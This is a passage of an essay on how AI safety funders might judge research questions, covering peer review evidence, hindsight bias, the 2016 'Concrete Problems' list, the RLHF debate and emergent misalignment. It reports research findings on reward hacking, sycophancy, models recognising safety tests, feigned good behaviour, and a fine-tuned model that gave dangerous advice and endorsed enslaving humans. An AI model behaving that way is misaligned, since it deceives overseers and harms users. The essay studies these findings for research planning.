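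The two analyses have similar numerical results, although one seems to support peer review and the other to refute it. The projects in Li and Agha's data averaged 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574, so a 15 per cent difference is about 44 citations, or less than 8 per cent of a standard deviation. In a simple linear model, a difference that small accounts for about 0.6 per cent of the variation. Peer review scores can therefore be associated with 15 per cent fewer citations on average and still have almost no power to predict how often a single project will be cited.

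The number of projects a funder pays for determines which figure matters more. Suppose one batch of 1,000 projects has scores one standard deviation better than another batch of 1,000. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the better-scored batch will collect more citations about 95 per cent of the time. With 50 projects in each batch, that falls to about 65 per cent. The NIH can therefore benefit from a skill at scoring projects that would be worth much less to an AI safety funder with a few dozen grants.

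Reviewers are also better at identifying the very best projects than at ranking the good ones below them. Fang and colleagues found that projects with a percentile score of 2 or better drew significantly more citations than the rest, but scores between 3 and 20 predicted very little. Funding cutoffs usually fall in that range, so they suggested that reviewers identify the top fifth of projects and that the agency choose among those at random or according to its priorities.

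They also warned that even the weak link they found might be partly due to when the projects were funded. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while competition for grants became tougher, so later projects tended to have both better scores and more citations. This can't explain Li and Agha's result, because they compared each project only with others that the same panel had scored in the same year.

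But because of that precaution, their result shows only that specialists can rank proposals in their own field slightly better than chance. The funder with the pathogen test and the mathematical theory has to compare two fields, and neither analysis tested whether anyone can do that.

### Disagreement about the best proposals

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications and found no agreement among reviewers about the applications' quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on who read an application than on what was in it. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent in how they turned weaknesses into a score, but four weaknesses might mean a good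 score from one reviewer and a poor score from another.

However, the NIH had funded all 25 applications, so the weak ones were already gone. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed how much this matters. The usual measure of agreement is reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals. Suppose those differences contribute 3 units of variance to a reviewer's score and the reviewer's personal opinion contributes 5:

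3 / (3 + 5) = 0.375

If quality follows a bell curve, the variance within the best fifth is only about 22 per cent of the variance in the whole group, which is 0.66 units. For the same reviewers reading only those proposals, the reliability is

0.66 / (0.66 + 5) ≈ 0.12

The reviewers now have much smaller differences to detect, although their skill has not declined. Pier and colleagues' estimate was zero, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.14, so their data don't rule out a true value of 0.12.

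The same thing happens with real scores. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee's *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity of grant peer review* analysed 72 biomedical applications, each scored by three reviewers. Across all 72, the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.37, which implies about 0.64 for the average of three. When the analysis included only the best applications, several reliability estimates fell to zero.

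Other funders' records show a similar drop. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* set a hypothetical funding cut-off and found that pairs of reviewers agreed on which side an application fell for 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications, but for only 33 to 35 per cent of the top ones. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* describes a two-stage competition in which reliability was 0.54 in the first stage and 0.25 in the second, which a third of applicants reached. The two stages used different criteria, so the selection of applicants may not explain the whole drop.

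Choosing better reviewers may not help much. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, where average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. Only 3.1 per cent of the variation in disagreement came from stable habits of individual reviewers. Reviewers the funders had picked for their subject knowledge disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Hesselberg and colleagues expected clearer criteria and more structured forms to help only a little.

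Erosheva and colleagues argue against the charge that reviewers score at random, but their argument doesn't help a funder who has already removed the weak proposals and can fund only half of the rest. The choice among strong proposals matters because their results differ enormously. Half of the projects in Li and Agha's data drew 116 citations or fewer, while the average was 291, so a minority must have drawn a great many. Reviewers mostly failed to predict which ones. Either they missed signs in the proposals or the outcome depended on things that hadn't happened yet, and we can't tell which from the scores.

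### What happened to rejected papers

Li and Agha, like Fang and colleagues, could study only projects that the NIH had funded, because a proposal that nobody funds usually leaves nothing to measure. If the NIH rejected a very important proposal and the applicant gave up, their data would not show the mistake.

Papers are easier to track, because a rejected paper already exists and its authors can send it elsewhere. Siler, Lee and Bero's *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (2014) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. Bloom's *Peer review and gatekeeping* (2014) names the journals as *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. They accepted 62 of the manuscripts. Other journals published about four-fifths of the rest, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of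 article importance* (2014).

On average, the editors' and reviewers' judgements matched later citations. Manuscripts that editors rejected without consulting reviewers were later cited less than those rejected after review, and manuscripts with worse reviews were cited less than those with better ones. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited manuscripts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Chinese-language summary, *分析科学同行评审的有效性* (2015), adds that editors had rejected 12 of the 14 without sending them to reviewers.

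The journals accepted none of the top 14 papers, but chance alone could explain this. The 62 papers they accepted made up only about 8 per cent of the manuscripts that were eventually published somewhere. A random draw of 62 would be expected to include about one of the top 14, and would have roughly a one-in-three chance of including none. So the journals did no better than a random draw at picking the top papers, but 14 papers are too few to show that they did worse.

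Comparing accepted with rejected papers also overstates how well reviewers predict citations, because publication in a famous journal itself brings readers and therefore citations. Economists often post drafts before publication, so the economists Card and DellaVigna, whose work Clancy describes in *What does peer review know?*, could follow papers that economics journals had rejected. Among these, papers with better reviews still received more citations. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* compared rejected manuscripts with other papers in the journals that later published them. On average, a rejected manuscript received only 40.3 per cent as many citations as the median paper in its new journal. Both results suggest that reviewers detect real weaknesses and that journal prestige does not fully explain the difference in citations.

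The test from the field closest to AI safety comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26 per cent. Each committee accepted about half of the papers that the other accepted. If both had chosen at random, that share would have been just under a quarter.

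The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, after it had grown a great deal. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues again found that a second committee would have changed about half of the accepted list (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, 2023). The two committees disagreed on 23.0 per cent of papers in 2021, according to *The Review Lottery* (2026).

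Two committees can agree and both be wrong, for example if both favour papers with long reference lists. So in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) went back to the 2014 papers seven years later and compared the reviewers' scores with citations. They put citations on a logarithmic scale so that a few hugely cited papers would not dominate.

| Reviewers' score | Papers | Correlation with later citations |
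|---|---|---|
| Quality | 414 accepted | 0.05 |
| Potential for major impact | 414 accepted | 0.16 |
| Reviewer's confidence in the review | 414 accepted | 0.25 |
| Quality | 680 rejected | 0.22 |

For accepted papers, the quality score had no detectable relationship with citations. A yes-or-no question on whether the work was different enough to have a major impact did somewhat better, but its correlation of 0.16 explains less than 3 per cent of the variation. Funders who care about importance should probably still ask about it directly. The reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations best. Cortes and Lawrence suspected that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, and that clear papers attract more readers.

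Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. Part of that contrast may arise because accepted papers have similar scores, which lowers any correlation, as Erosheva and colleagues described. If quality scores followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.25 with citations across all submissions, the correlation would be about 0.13 among the top quarter and 0.19 among the rest. The actual correlation for accepted papers was lower, at 0.05, but in a sample of 414 the gap could be due to chance. The figure for rejected papers covers only the 680 of 1,264 that Cortes and Lawrence could find, and the missing ones may include many that their authors abandoned.

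Adding reviewers would not solve this. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55 with each other, much higher than either is likely to have had with citations. With enough reviewers per paper to remove all the noise, a correlation of 0.25 with citations would rise only to about 0.34. The remaining error comes from mistakes that reviewers share or from things that a reader of the paper can't know.

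### Unconventional work and late recognition

Random errors by reviewers lead a funder to reject some good projects of every kind. Consistently rejecting the most original projects would be worse, because a large budget would not average out that error. *Peer review effectiveness* (2016), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), repeats Siler and colleagues' warning that methods that raise the average quality of published science may also increase the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work.

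Statsguy, in *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?*, objects that Siler and colleagues had no data to support the idea that reviewers reject radical work, and that citation counts are a poor measure of whether a paper breaks new ground. The objection seems right. A large, careful and conventional clinical trial can draw thousands of citations. To test for a bias against originality, someone would have to measure how original each manuscript was before looking at what happened to it.

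Li and Agha's results are evidence against the view that panels mark down the boldest proposals. A score one standard deviation worse went with about 15 per cent fewer citations overall, but with 22 per cent fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1 per cent of their year. If panels were marking down the boldest proposals, the link should have been weaker for those papers, but it was stronger. We would also expect a weaker link at the top if, as Rescher claims, importance and unpredictability go together. This is only modest evidence against him, because he measured importance by how much an answer revises existing knowledge, not by citations. The data also leave out proposals that the NIH rejected and those that scientists never wrote because they seemed too odd to get past a panel.

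About 1 per cent of the projects had percentiles worse than 50, which would normally have ruled them out, but NIH staff funded them anyway. These projects drew more citations than expected from their scores. The staff may have recognised promise that the panels had undervalued, although the group is small and unusual.

Late recognition makes any such bias harder to find. For example, anyone who judged Peirce's 1879 paper on the economy of research by its citations would have called it a failure before Rescher revived it.

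A slower start than usual can have the same effect over a much shorter period. Suppose one paper draws 20 citations a year for five years and then none, while another draws 2 a year for ten years and then 30 a year. The first leads by 100 to 14 after seven years, but the second leads by 320 to 100 after twenty. Cortes and Lawrence's assessment window (the time between the research and the judgement of it) was seven years. Li and Agha counted citations up to 2013, so their window was thirty-three years for a project from 1980 but only five for one from 2008.

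If unconventional work tends to take longer to catch on, a study that tracks papers for only a short time will count much of it as unimportant, and the reviewers who rejected it will appear to have been right. Tracking papers for longer would correct this, but the results would describe reviewers from decades ago, in a field that may have changed greatly since. In AI safety, the results would probably also come too late for the decisions that the research was supposed to inform.

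### Language models as judges of research ideas

A language model can read far more papers than any reviewer and is under less time pressure. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, proposed that such models could predict the results of AI experiments better than human experts. They gave models a research goal, a set of benchmarks (standard tests of performance) and descriptions of two competing ideas, then asked which idea would do better on the benchmarks.

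Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even with software that retrieved relevant papers. Wen and colleagues took this as evidence that models need proper preparation for the task, not that the task is impossible. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) supports this view. It used published leaderboard results to train models that need fairly little compute to compare ideas, and these matched or outperformed the leading general models. The work covered only research on language processing and didn't establish how much the trained models would help researchers draw up a shortlist.

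By October 2026 the experiments had become much larger. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and four universities, drew on more than 2,600 records of experiments that had used over 171,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Language models ranked proposed changes to how an AI system is trained or run before anyone tried them. When the models also received lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting, the correlation between their rankings and the actual results rose by 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect order.

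The researchers then let the models choose a limited number of experiments to run over several rounds. The best improvement they found was 15.8 per cent larger with lessons from the same setting, and 11.6 per cent larger with lessons from other settings. Across 13 models, adding these lessons could help more than switching models or letting the model reason for longer. This is a reason to keep detailed records of past safety experiments, including the failures that researchers seldom publish, in order to make better predictions about new ones.

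All of this work is about which method will perform best once somebody has chosen the question and decided how to measure success. Two ways of making a model refuse dangerous requests can be compared on the same benchmark, but the pathogen test and the mathematical theory answer different questions. Even with perfect predictions of every benchmark result, the funder would not know which of the two matters more.

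A model that reliably predicts which approaches to a question will work could help in narrower ways, by letting the funder better estimate the question's tractability and perhaps by making some experiments unnecessary.

Teaching a model to judge the importance of questions would be much harder than teaching it to predict which of two methods will score higher. An experiment can settle which method is better within a reasonable time, but there is no comparable record of which questions mattered. Citations are the obvious substitute, but a model trained on them would learn to predict citations and would miss any importance that citations don't reflect.

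The model would also be hard to check, because its training data may show how old questions turned out, and a correct judgement about them could be recall rather than prediction. Wen and colleagues dealt with this by also testing their system on unpublished projects. A fair test of judgements about importance would need questions that nobody had answered when the model was trained, and it would take years to see which ones mattered, by which time newer models would have replaced the one tested.

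### What citations can show about safety

Citations record that other researchers mentioned a piece of work. Erosheva and colleagues note that critics think citation and publication counts fail to track novelty, rigour and potential. Cortes and Lawrence, who relied on citations, acknowledged that citation counts also don't measure industry adoption, use in government policy or what the public learns from a result. Such effects are much of the purpose of AI safety research, whereas they are side effects for a machine learning conference.

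Suppose the pathogen test shows that the company's model is dangerous, and the company repairs the model before release. The company might never publish the result, because a paper explaining how the model helped could also help an attacker. The test would have changed a decision and perhaps prevented deaths, but received no citations. But a published set of test questions might collect thousands of citations from researchers who use it to compare models, even if no company has delayed or changed a model because of it.

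Citation counts also rise whether a theory is used to reduce the danger from AI or to increase it. If engineers use the mathematical theory mainly to build more capable systems, their papers will cite it just as safety researchers' papers would. The count would rise fastest if the theory were most useful to the people who increase the danger.

Medicine has a milder form of this problem. Li and Agha wrote that they would ideally have linked grants to patients' health and survival, but that such measures were too difficult to construct. Hospitals at least record illnesses and deaths, while a prevented AI disaster leaves no record to compare with the reviewers' scores.

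Citations are still useful where research can reduce risk only by influencing other researchers. The mathematical theory is an example, because someone would have to turn it into a method before any company could use it. If hardly anyone in the field has cited it after ten years, it has probably not helped, although Peirce's paper shows that it still could. For the pathogen test, the funder would learn more by asking the company what it did with the result.

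## Which AI safety questions turned out to matter

Citations can't show whether a safety question mattered, so someone has to review old questions one at a time. A fair way to do this is to start with a list that researchers wrote at a known date. For each question, the assessor records what the researchers expected, using only what they wrote at the time, and then finds out what happened later. The assessor then gives the question separate scores for knowledge revision, decision value and risk reduction.

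The list has to include questions that turned out not to matter. Suppose experts once judged 100 questions promising and 1,000 unpromising, and that 5 of the promising ones and 10 of the unpromising ones turned out to matter. The promising questions were then five times as likely to matter (5 per cent against 1 per cent). A historian who studied only the 15 successes would find that experts had dismissed two-thirds of them, and might wrongly advise funders to ignore experts.

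### Hindsight bias

An assessor who knows how things turned out will also find it hard to judge what anyone could have foreseen, because people who know an outcome tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this tendency, called hindsight bias, in experiments from 1975. A medical journal reprinted his paper as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003).

Fischhoff gave students a short account of an event they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked them to estimate the probability of each of four outcomes. He told one group nothing about the outcome, and told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened. Students who were told nothing gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. In all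 24 comparisons of this kind, telling students that an outcome had happened raised their estimate of its probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It multiplied the odds more for outcomes that had seemed less likely.

The reports also changed which facts students thought had mattered. The account included the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one version of the experiment, students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkas had won. Someone reading an old research agenda today will likewise notice the sentences that came true.

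Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helps. When Fischhoff told students to answer as if they didn't know it, the average gap was still 9.2 points. When he asked them to guess the answers of other students who hadn't known it, the gap was 8.7 points. In a related study, people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When recalling their predictions weeks or months later, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they thought had happened.

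Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in FORRT's replication database, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. The evidence for hindsight bias about research results looks better. Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that people overestimate how well they would have predicted the results of scientific experiments, and FORRT records a successful replication with 608 participants. The effect was smaller when people had to consider how the research could have turned out otherwise. An assessor can also consider other possible outcomes, but a prediction written down beforehand is much better evidence.

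### Five problems from 2016

In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of AI safety problems that suits this kind of check. Chris Olah, one of the six, wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016) that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and that they wanted to connect it to real machine learning research. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) called the problems very practical.

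Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five ways in which a badly designed system could cause an accident, and illustrated each with a robot that cleans offices. They didn't rank the five, but they expected the problems to matter more as systems acted more independently, worked in more complicated settings, and relied more on reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). They also proposed experiments for each problem.

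In the side effects problem, a robot rewarded only for cleaning knocks over a vase because that is quicker. Its designers can penalise broken vases, but they can't list everything else it should leave alone. Amodei and colleagues hoped for a general penalty on disturbing the environment that would carry over from one task to another. They recognised that a robot trying to prevent all change would interfere with other people's work, and that one trying to limit its own influence might smash the vase to remove the option of smashing it later. They suggested starting with a toy world of blocks and vases.

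Commercial language models came to rely on a different approach, learning from people's judgements of what they do. A person can mark a model down for breaking a vase without having a general theory of side effects. Paul Christiano, another of the six, later wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that much of the earlier work on AI alignment was necessary only if learning from human judgements required an impractical number of them. The danger of side effects remains, since an AI agent that tidies a company's files can still delete something nobody told it to keep.

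Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. Amodei and colleagues expected this to become more common as systems grew more complex, and warned that systems could also exploit a reward produced by a trained model. Within about a year, Christiano and others were training a simulated robot hand on human judgements, and it learned to win approval by hovering between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to have grasped it. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* cites the hand alongside a later problem, that larger language models trained this way tend to gain approval by agreeing insincerely with their users.

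One proposed defence was to plant weaknesses that a well-behaved system would leave alone, and to stop any system that exploited them. Amodei and colleagues cautioned that a capable enough agent might recognise the trap. Ten years later, the second Singapore document reported much the same problem with models that recognise safety tests. By Rescher's standard, reward hacking is not very important, because researchers expected it and had little to revise when it appeared. Its decision value is much higher, because anyone who trains a system on a score has to check how the system earned it.

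Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when carefully checking its work every time is impractical. Amodei and colleagues proposed rewarding a robot only occasionally and letting it learn to predict the reward the rest of the time. They suggested testing this first on a simple balancing task, with the reward visible in a random 10 per cent of attempts, and then on Atari games. One approach they called "particularly promising" was a hierarchy in which a system hands parts of its task to subordinate systems. Companies adopted a simpler approach from the same list, training a model to predict human judgements. The general problem remains open, because people can't always judge the work of a system that knows more than they do. Oversight of AI agents came fourth in the 2025 survey, and companies now leave some of it to other AI systems.

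Safe exploration is the problem of keeping a system from doing harm while it learns by trying things out. A cleaning robot should experiment with mopping, for example, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described this as probably the most studied of its five problems, and called for a standard set of simulated environments with many different traps. The problem mattered less for language models for some years, because a bad answer in training only received a low score. It matters more once companies train agents that can act on real computers, where a mistake made while learning can harm people outside the company.

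The last problem, distributional shift, occurs when a system meets conditions that differ from its training. Amodei and colleagues worried that it would then be confidently wrong, like a robot that washes an office pet with soap because it has never seen one. They proposed trying to build a speech recogniser that could detect its own uncertainty about noisy or accented speech. The most surprising later result in this area came in 2025, when researchers found that training a model to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to ordinary questions. This was a different kind of failure, because the model had understood the questions.

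On this evidence, a rough scoring in late 2026 might look like this:

| Problem | Knowledge revision | Decision value | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Low | Low so far | Little evidence |
| Reward hacking | Low | High | Little evidence |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | Disputed |
| Safe exploration | Low | Low so far | Little evidence |
| Distributional shift | High | Medium | Little evidence |

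Another assessor could reasonably move many of these entries up or down a step. Safety funders care most about the last column, but hardly anyone can fill it in because nobody knows how many accidents the research prevented. The scores also depend heavily on when they are assigned. Distributional shift would probably have scored lower for knowledge revision in 2022, before anybody had noticed the effect of insecure code, and safe exploration may score higher by 2030.

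A funder in 2016 who favoured well-developed fields would have started with safe exploration, which has done worse than scalable oversight so far. A funder who favoured neglected questions would have done better. But five problems are far too few to establish a rule, and the authors' careers affected the result. Amodei was Christiano's manager at OpenAI and persuaded him to use real human feedback from the start. Christiano believes that the team of John Schulman, another author of the list, built ChatGPT. Scalable oversight may have done well partly because people who thought it important went on to work on it, in which case the list influenced the outcome as much as it predicted it.

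*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared the list with real accidents. For three of the five problems, it found a real case that fitted the description and looked for what the 2016 framework missed. Finding a case confirms that a problem occurs outside the laboratory, but doesn't show how common the problem is or whether other problems deserved a place on the list more.

Some questions that funders now care about were not among the five problems. The 2016 paper gave one line each to privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy, although it said that research on them had "both urgency and great promise". The pathogen test would have come under abuse, so a funder who treated the five problems as a complete ranking would have left it out. Tests of that kind came second in the 2025 survey.

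The mathematical theory had no obvious place in the framework either. According to Amodei and colleagues, an accident could happen because the designer chose the wrong objective, because the right one was too expensive to check, or because the system learned from poor data or was too simple to learn well. A system that understands its situation, receives the right reward and still pursues some other goal doesn't fit any of these descriptions. In 2023, Christiano said that whether models would come to feign good behaviour despite simple countermeasures was a completely open empirical question. He thought the existing arguments made this plausible but could not justify 90 per cent confidence rather than 50. So by then a funder could see that an experiment might change many people's minds, whatever the result. The question has since become more pressing because some models recognise when they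 are being tested, though this doesn't prove they have a goal to hide.

### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with people comparing a system's outputs and picking the better ones. Researchers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Christiano started writing about training AI systems on human judgements in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. He thought that any simple plan for making AI safe would involve people evaluating what a system does, and he wanted to get a basic version working so that he could study where it failed. He recalls that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017, and many safety researchers, thought it was impractical to train systems on something as expensive as human judgements.

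If he remembers correctly, a survey at the time would have given the question a low score for tractability. However, he was writing after the method had succeeded, and memories of forecasts can be unreliable once the outcome is known. People who predicted the results of Nixon's trips misremembered their forecasts within months. The 2016 list is firmer evidence because it was written before the method succeeded. According to the list, training a model to predict reward "may be eminently feasible", so at least six researchers already took the idea seriously.

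Even supporters of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) were wrong about the timing. A mid-2017 prototype with language models didn't look good enough to expand. Christiano had aimed to finish a language model version in the first half of 2018, but the team completed its first such project in 2019. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) reports that by 2023 RLHF had become the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models, and that researchers had done relatively little public work to catalogue its flaws. Work on RLHF has probably affected more decisions about how to train AI than work on almost any other safety question.

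People who know the history well disagree about whether the research made anyone safer. Christiano argued that it had. He wrote that researchers can hardly work on the harder problems of supervising AI until somebody has implemented the basic solution and seen it go wrong. More ambitious proposals, such as debate between AI systems, use many of the same parts. He also thought the field learned how to turn theory into working systems.

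Christiano's critics objected that RLHF makes AI more useful and therefore more profitable, which brings dangerous systems closer. He replied that RLHF did not yet matter much to companies' profits, and that as it came to matter more, other people would have developed it anyway. Critics also argued that RLHF may hide problems, since a model that has learned to look well behaved gives its developers less reason to investigate. Christiano replied that developers would otherwise have covered up the same problems in cruder ways, and that researchers could still train models without RLHF and study those.

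A critic, whom Christiano later called Oliver, disputed the claim about profits. He argued that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI development as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because anybody could talk to it easily and few people had realised how good language models already were. He thought ordinary training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

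Their disagreement narrowed as they put numbers on it. Oliver said he was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks. Oliver estimated 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies that RLHF accounted for at least 4 to 8 weeks. In a footnote he added to the post much later, Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

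Soon after the exchange with Oliver, Microsoft released a chatbot known as Sydney, which behaved erratically. Oliver took this as new evidence. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best method instead of RLHF. If that is right, RLHF was what made a chatbot fit to sell, which would count against Christiano's claim that ordinary training was nearly as good.

More time is unlikely to settle the matter, because the estimates depend on what companies would have done without RLHF, which nobody can observe. Neither man quantified the benefit to safety, so agreeing on the number of weeks still wouldn't show whether the work did more good than harm. Christiano himself found another criticism more compelling. Much of the follow-up research hadn't worked well on models as capable as GPT-3 and began to work only on later ones, so researchers could have waited and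 worked on something else in the meantime. He had misjudged the size of model needed by a factor of about 100.

A funder could have known part of this in 2016. Amodei and colleagues wrote that a good method of learning from limited rewards would probably be "useful for reinforcement learning, independent of its relevance to safety". They meant this as a recommendation, though a funder worried about faster AI development could have read it as a warning. The funder could not have predicted ChatGPT's popularity from it.

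### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security holes. Fine-tuning means training a model a little further. The model then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It gave dangerous advice to a user who said they were bored, expressed sympathy for Nazism and said that AI should enslave humans. Daniel Filan, who interviewed one of the researchers, Owain Evans, for a podcast, described the model's behaviour in response to innocuous questions as "comically evil".

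No funder had asked for the experiment that revealed emergent misalignment. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a post on the blog thezvi, reproduces the team's account of finding it by accident. Something odd in their other work suggested that a model might be misaligned, so they tested whether it was. They then looked for the cause. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The code alone was therefore not responsible, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter.

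Before anyone had seen it happen, nobody would have proposed studying whether fine-tuning a model on bad code makes it admire dictators. But developers usually assume that fine-tuning a model for one task won't change how it behaves on others, and anyone could have asked the broader question of what they would have to recheck if that were false. They would have to recheck every model they had tested for safety only before fine-tuning.

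Unusually, the team measured how surprising the result was before publishing it, so that hindsight could not bias the ratings. They showed researchers a long list of plausible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) quotes Evans's summary that researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans also told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted this kind of generalisation.

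After publication, several people said online that they had expected the result. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes one who argued that the researchers had deliberately trained the model to undermine human interests, so broader misalignment should follow fairly directly. Evans replied with the survey. Some of these people may have expected trouble, because AI safety researchers have long worried that training will generalise in strange ways. But that expectation is too vague to count as a prediction of this result, since it would have fitted a model that kept bringing up chess just as well. A funder could still have used it as a reason to pay for broad checks on fine-tuned models.

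The surprising result has held up in later work. Evans (2025), in a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment*, said the effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1 and persisted in models trained to reason at length. It also appeared in models that had not been trained on human preferences, so RLHF isn't needed to produce it. He suggested that the effect arises because fine-tuning rewards malice in one area while nothing pushes the model to stay well behaved elsewhere. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, reported the effect in several models and described the researchers' surprise as evidence of an alarming gap in the understanding of alignment.

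The original team found at most a slight effect in weaker models. Someone who ran the experiment a few years earlier might have found almost nothing and concluded that the question didn't matter. A funder who records such negative results should note which models the researchers used, because the results may not apply to the next generation.

The survey is good evidence that this result surprised people, but Evans called it a "little survey", and it covered only one research project. Teams are also more likely to publicise a survey when it shows that their findings were unexpected. To learn how often safety researchers are surprised, somebody would have to collect predictions before many experiments begin, including those that produce dull results.

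## Dividing funds when the ranking is unreliable

No funder's ranking would have put training a model on insecure code near the top, and better reviewers probably wouldn't have changed that. A funder who expects to miss important questions can try to improve the ranking or spend the money in ways that depend less on it.

### Ten projects and a budget of 20

Suppose a funder has a budget of 20 and ten proposals, each of which would cost 10 to carry out in full. One project is worth 100 and the rest are worth nothing. The funder could fully fund the two proposals that reviewers rank highest. If the valuable project is one of those two 45 per cent of the time, the expected value is 45. Two proposals picked at random would include it only 20 per cent of the time, so these reviewers are fairly good.

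The funder could instead pay for ten pilots at 1 each and give the remaining 10 to whichever project then looks best. The funder can complete only one project this way, but if the pilots identify the valuable one 60 per cent of the time, the expected value is 60. Funding the reviewers' top two projects is better if those two include the valuable project more than 60 per cent of the time.

Whether pilots can reach 60 per cent depends on how often they mislead. Let s be the chance that a pilot of the valuable project looks promising, and f the chance that a pilot of a worthless one does. The funder picks at random among the promising projects, or among all ten if none looks promising. The chance of picking the valuable one is

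s × [1 − (1 − f)¹⁰] / (10f) + (1 − s) × (1 − f)⁹ / 10

With s at 90 per cent and f at 10 per cent, the result is 59 per cent. If f rises to 30 per cent, the result drops to 29 per cent, because on average nearly three worthless projects look promising. The funder would then do better to trust the reviewers and skip the pilots.

Spreading funds across many pilots also helps only if the projects differ greatly in value. If all ten were worth 10, fully funding two would produce a total value of 20, while piloting all ten and fully funding one would produce 10. Research projects probably differ greatly in value more often than not, judging by the NIH projects, whose average citation count was far above the median.

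The pathogen test is well suited to a pilot because a week with a dozen volunteers would show whether they understand the task and whether the scoring works. A pilot may be less useful for the mathematical theory, since the first year of work could look much the same whether it leads to a breakthrough or a dead end.

### Staged funding

Staged funding extends the idea of pilots to a whole budget. The funder makes small first grants to many projects, then larger ones to those whose early results look best. The nearest evidence comes from structural biology, where *Exploit or Explore?* examined how laboratories divided their effort among more than 300,000 projects, each an attempt to find the three-dimensional structure of a molecule. In simulations where the laboratories did not explore, they produced much less and drew far fewer citations.

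Those laboratories got unusually clear feedback because each attempt either produced a structure or didn't. AI safety projects seldom fail so clearly. The laboratories were also dividing their own resources, so nobody had to write a proposal to reach the next stage. A simulation of what laboratories would have done is weaker evidence than a trial in which some funders use stages and others don't.

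Funding in stages also takes time. If the first grant lasts six months and the funder needs another three to compare results, an answer that a company needs within a year will probably be late. Applicants may also learn to propose whatever will look good after six months. A funder can reduce this problem by asking, before the pilot begins, what result would change its mind about the project. That result is easy to state for the pathogen test, and for the theory it might be a proof of one simple case or a counterexample that rules out the approach.

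### Backing people

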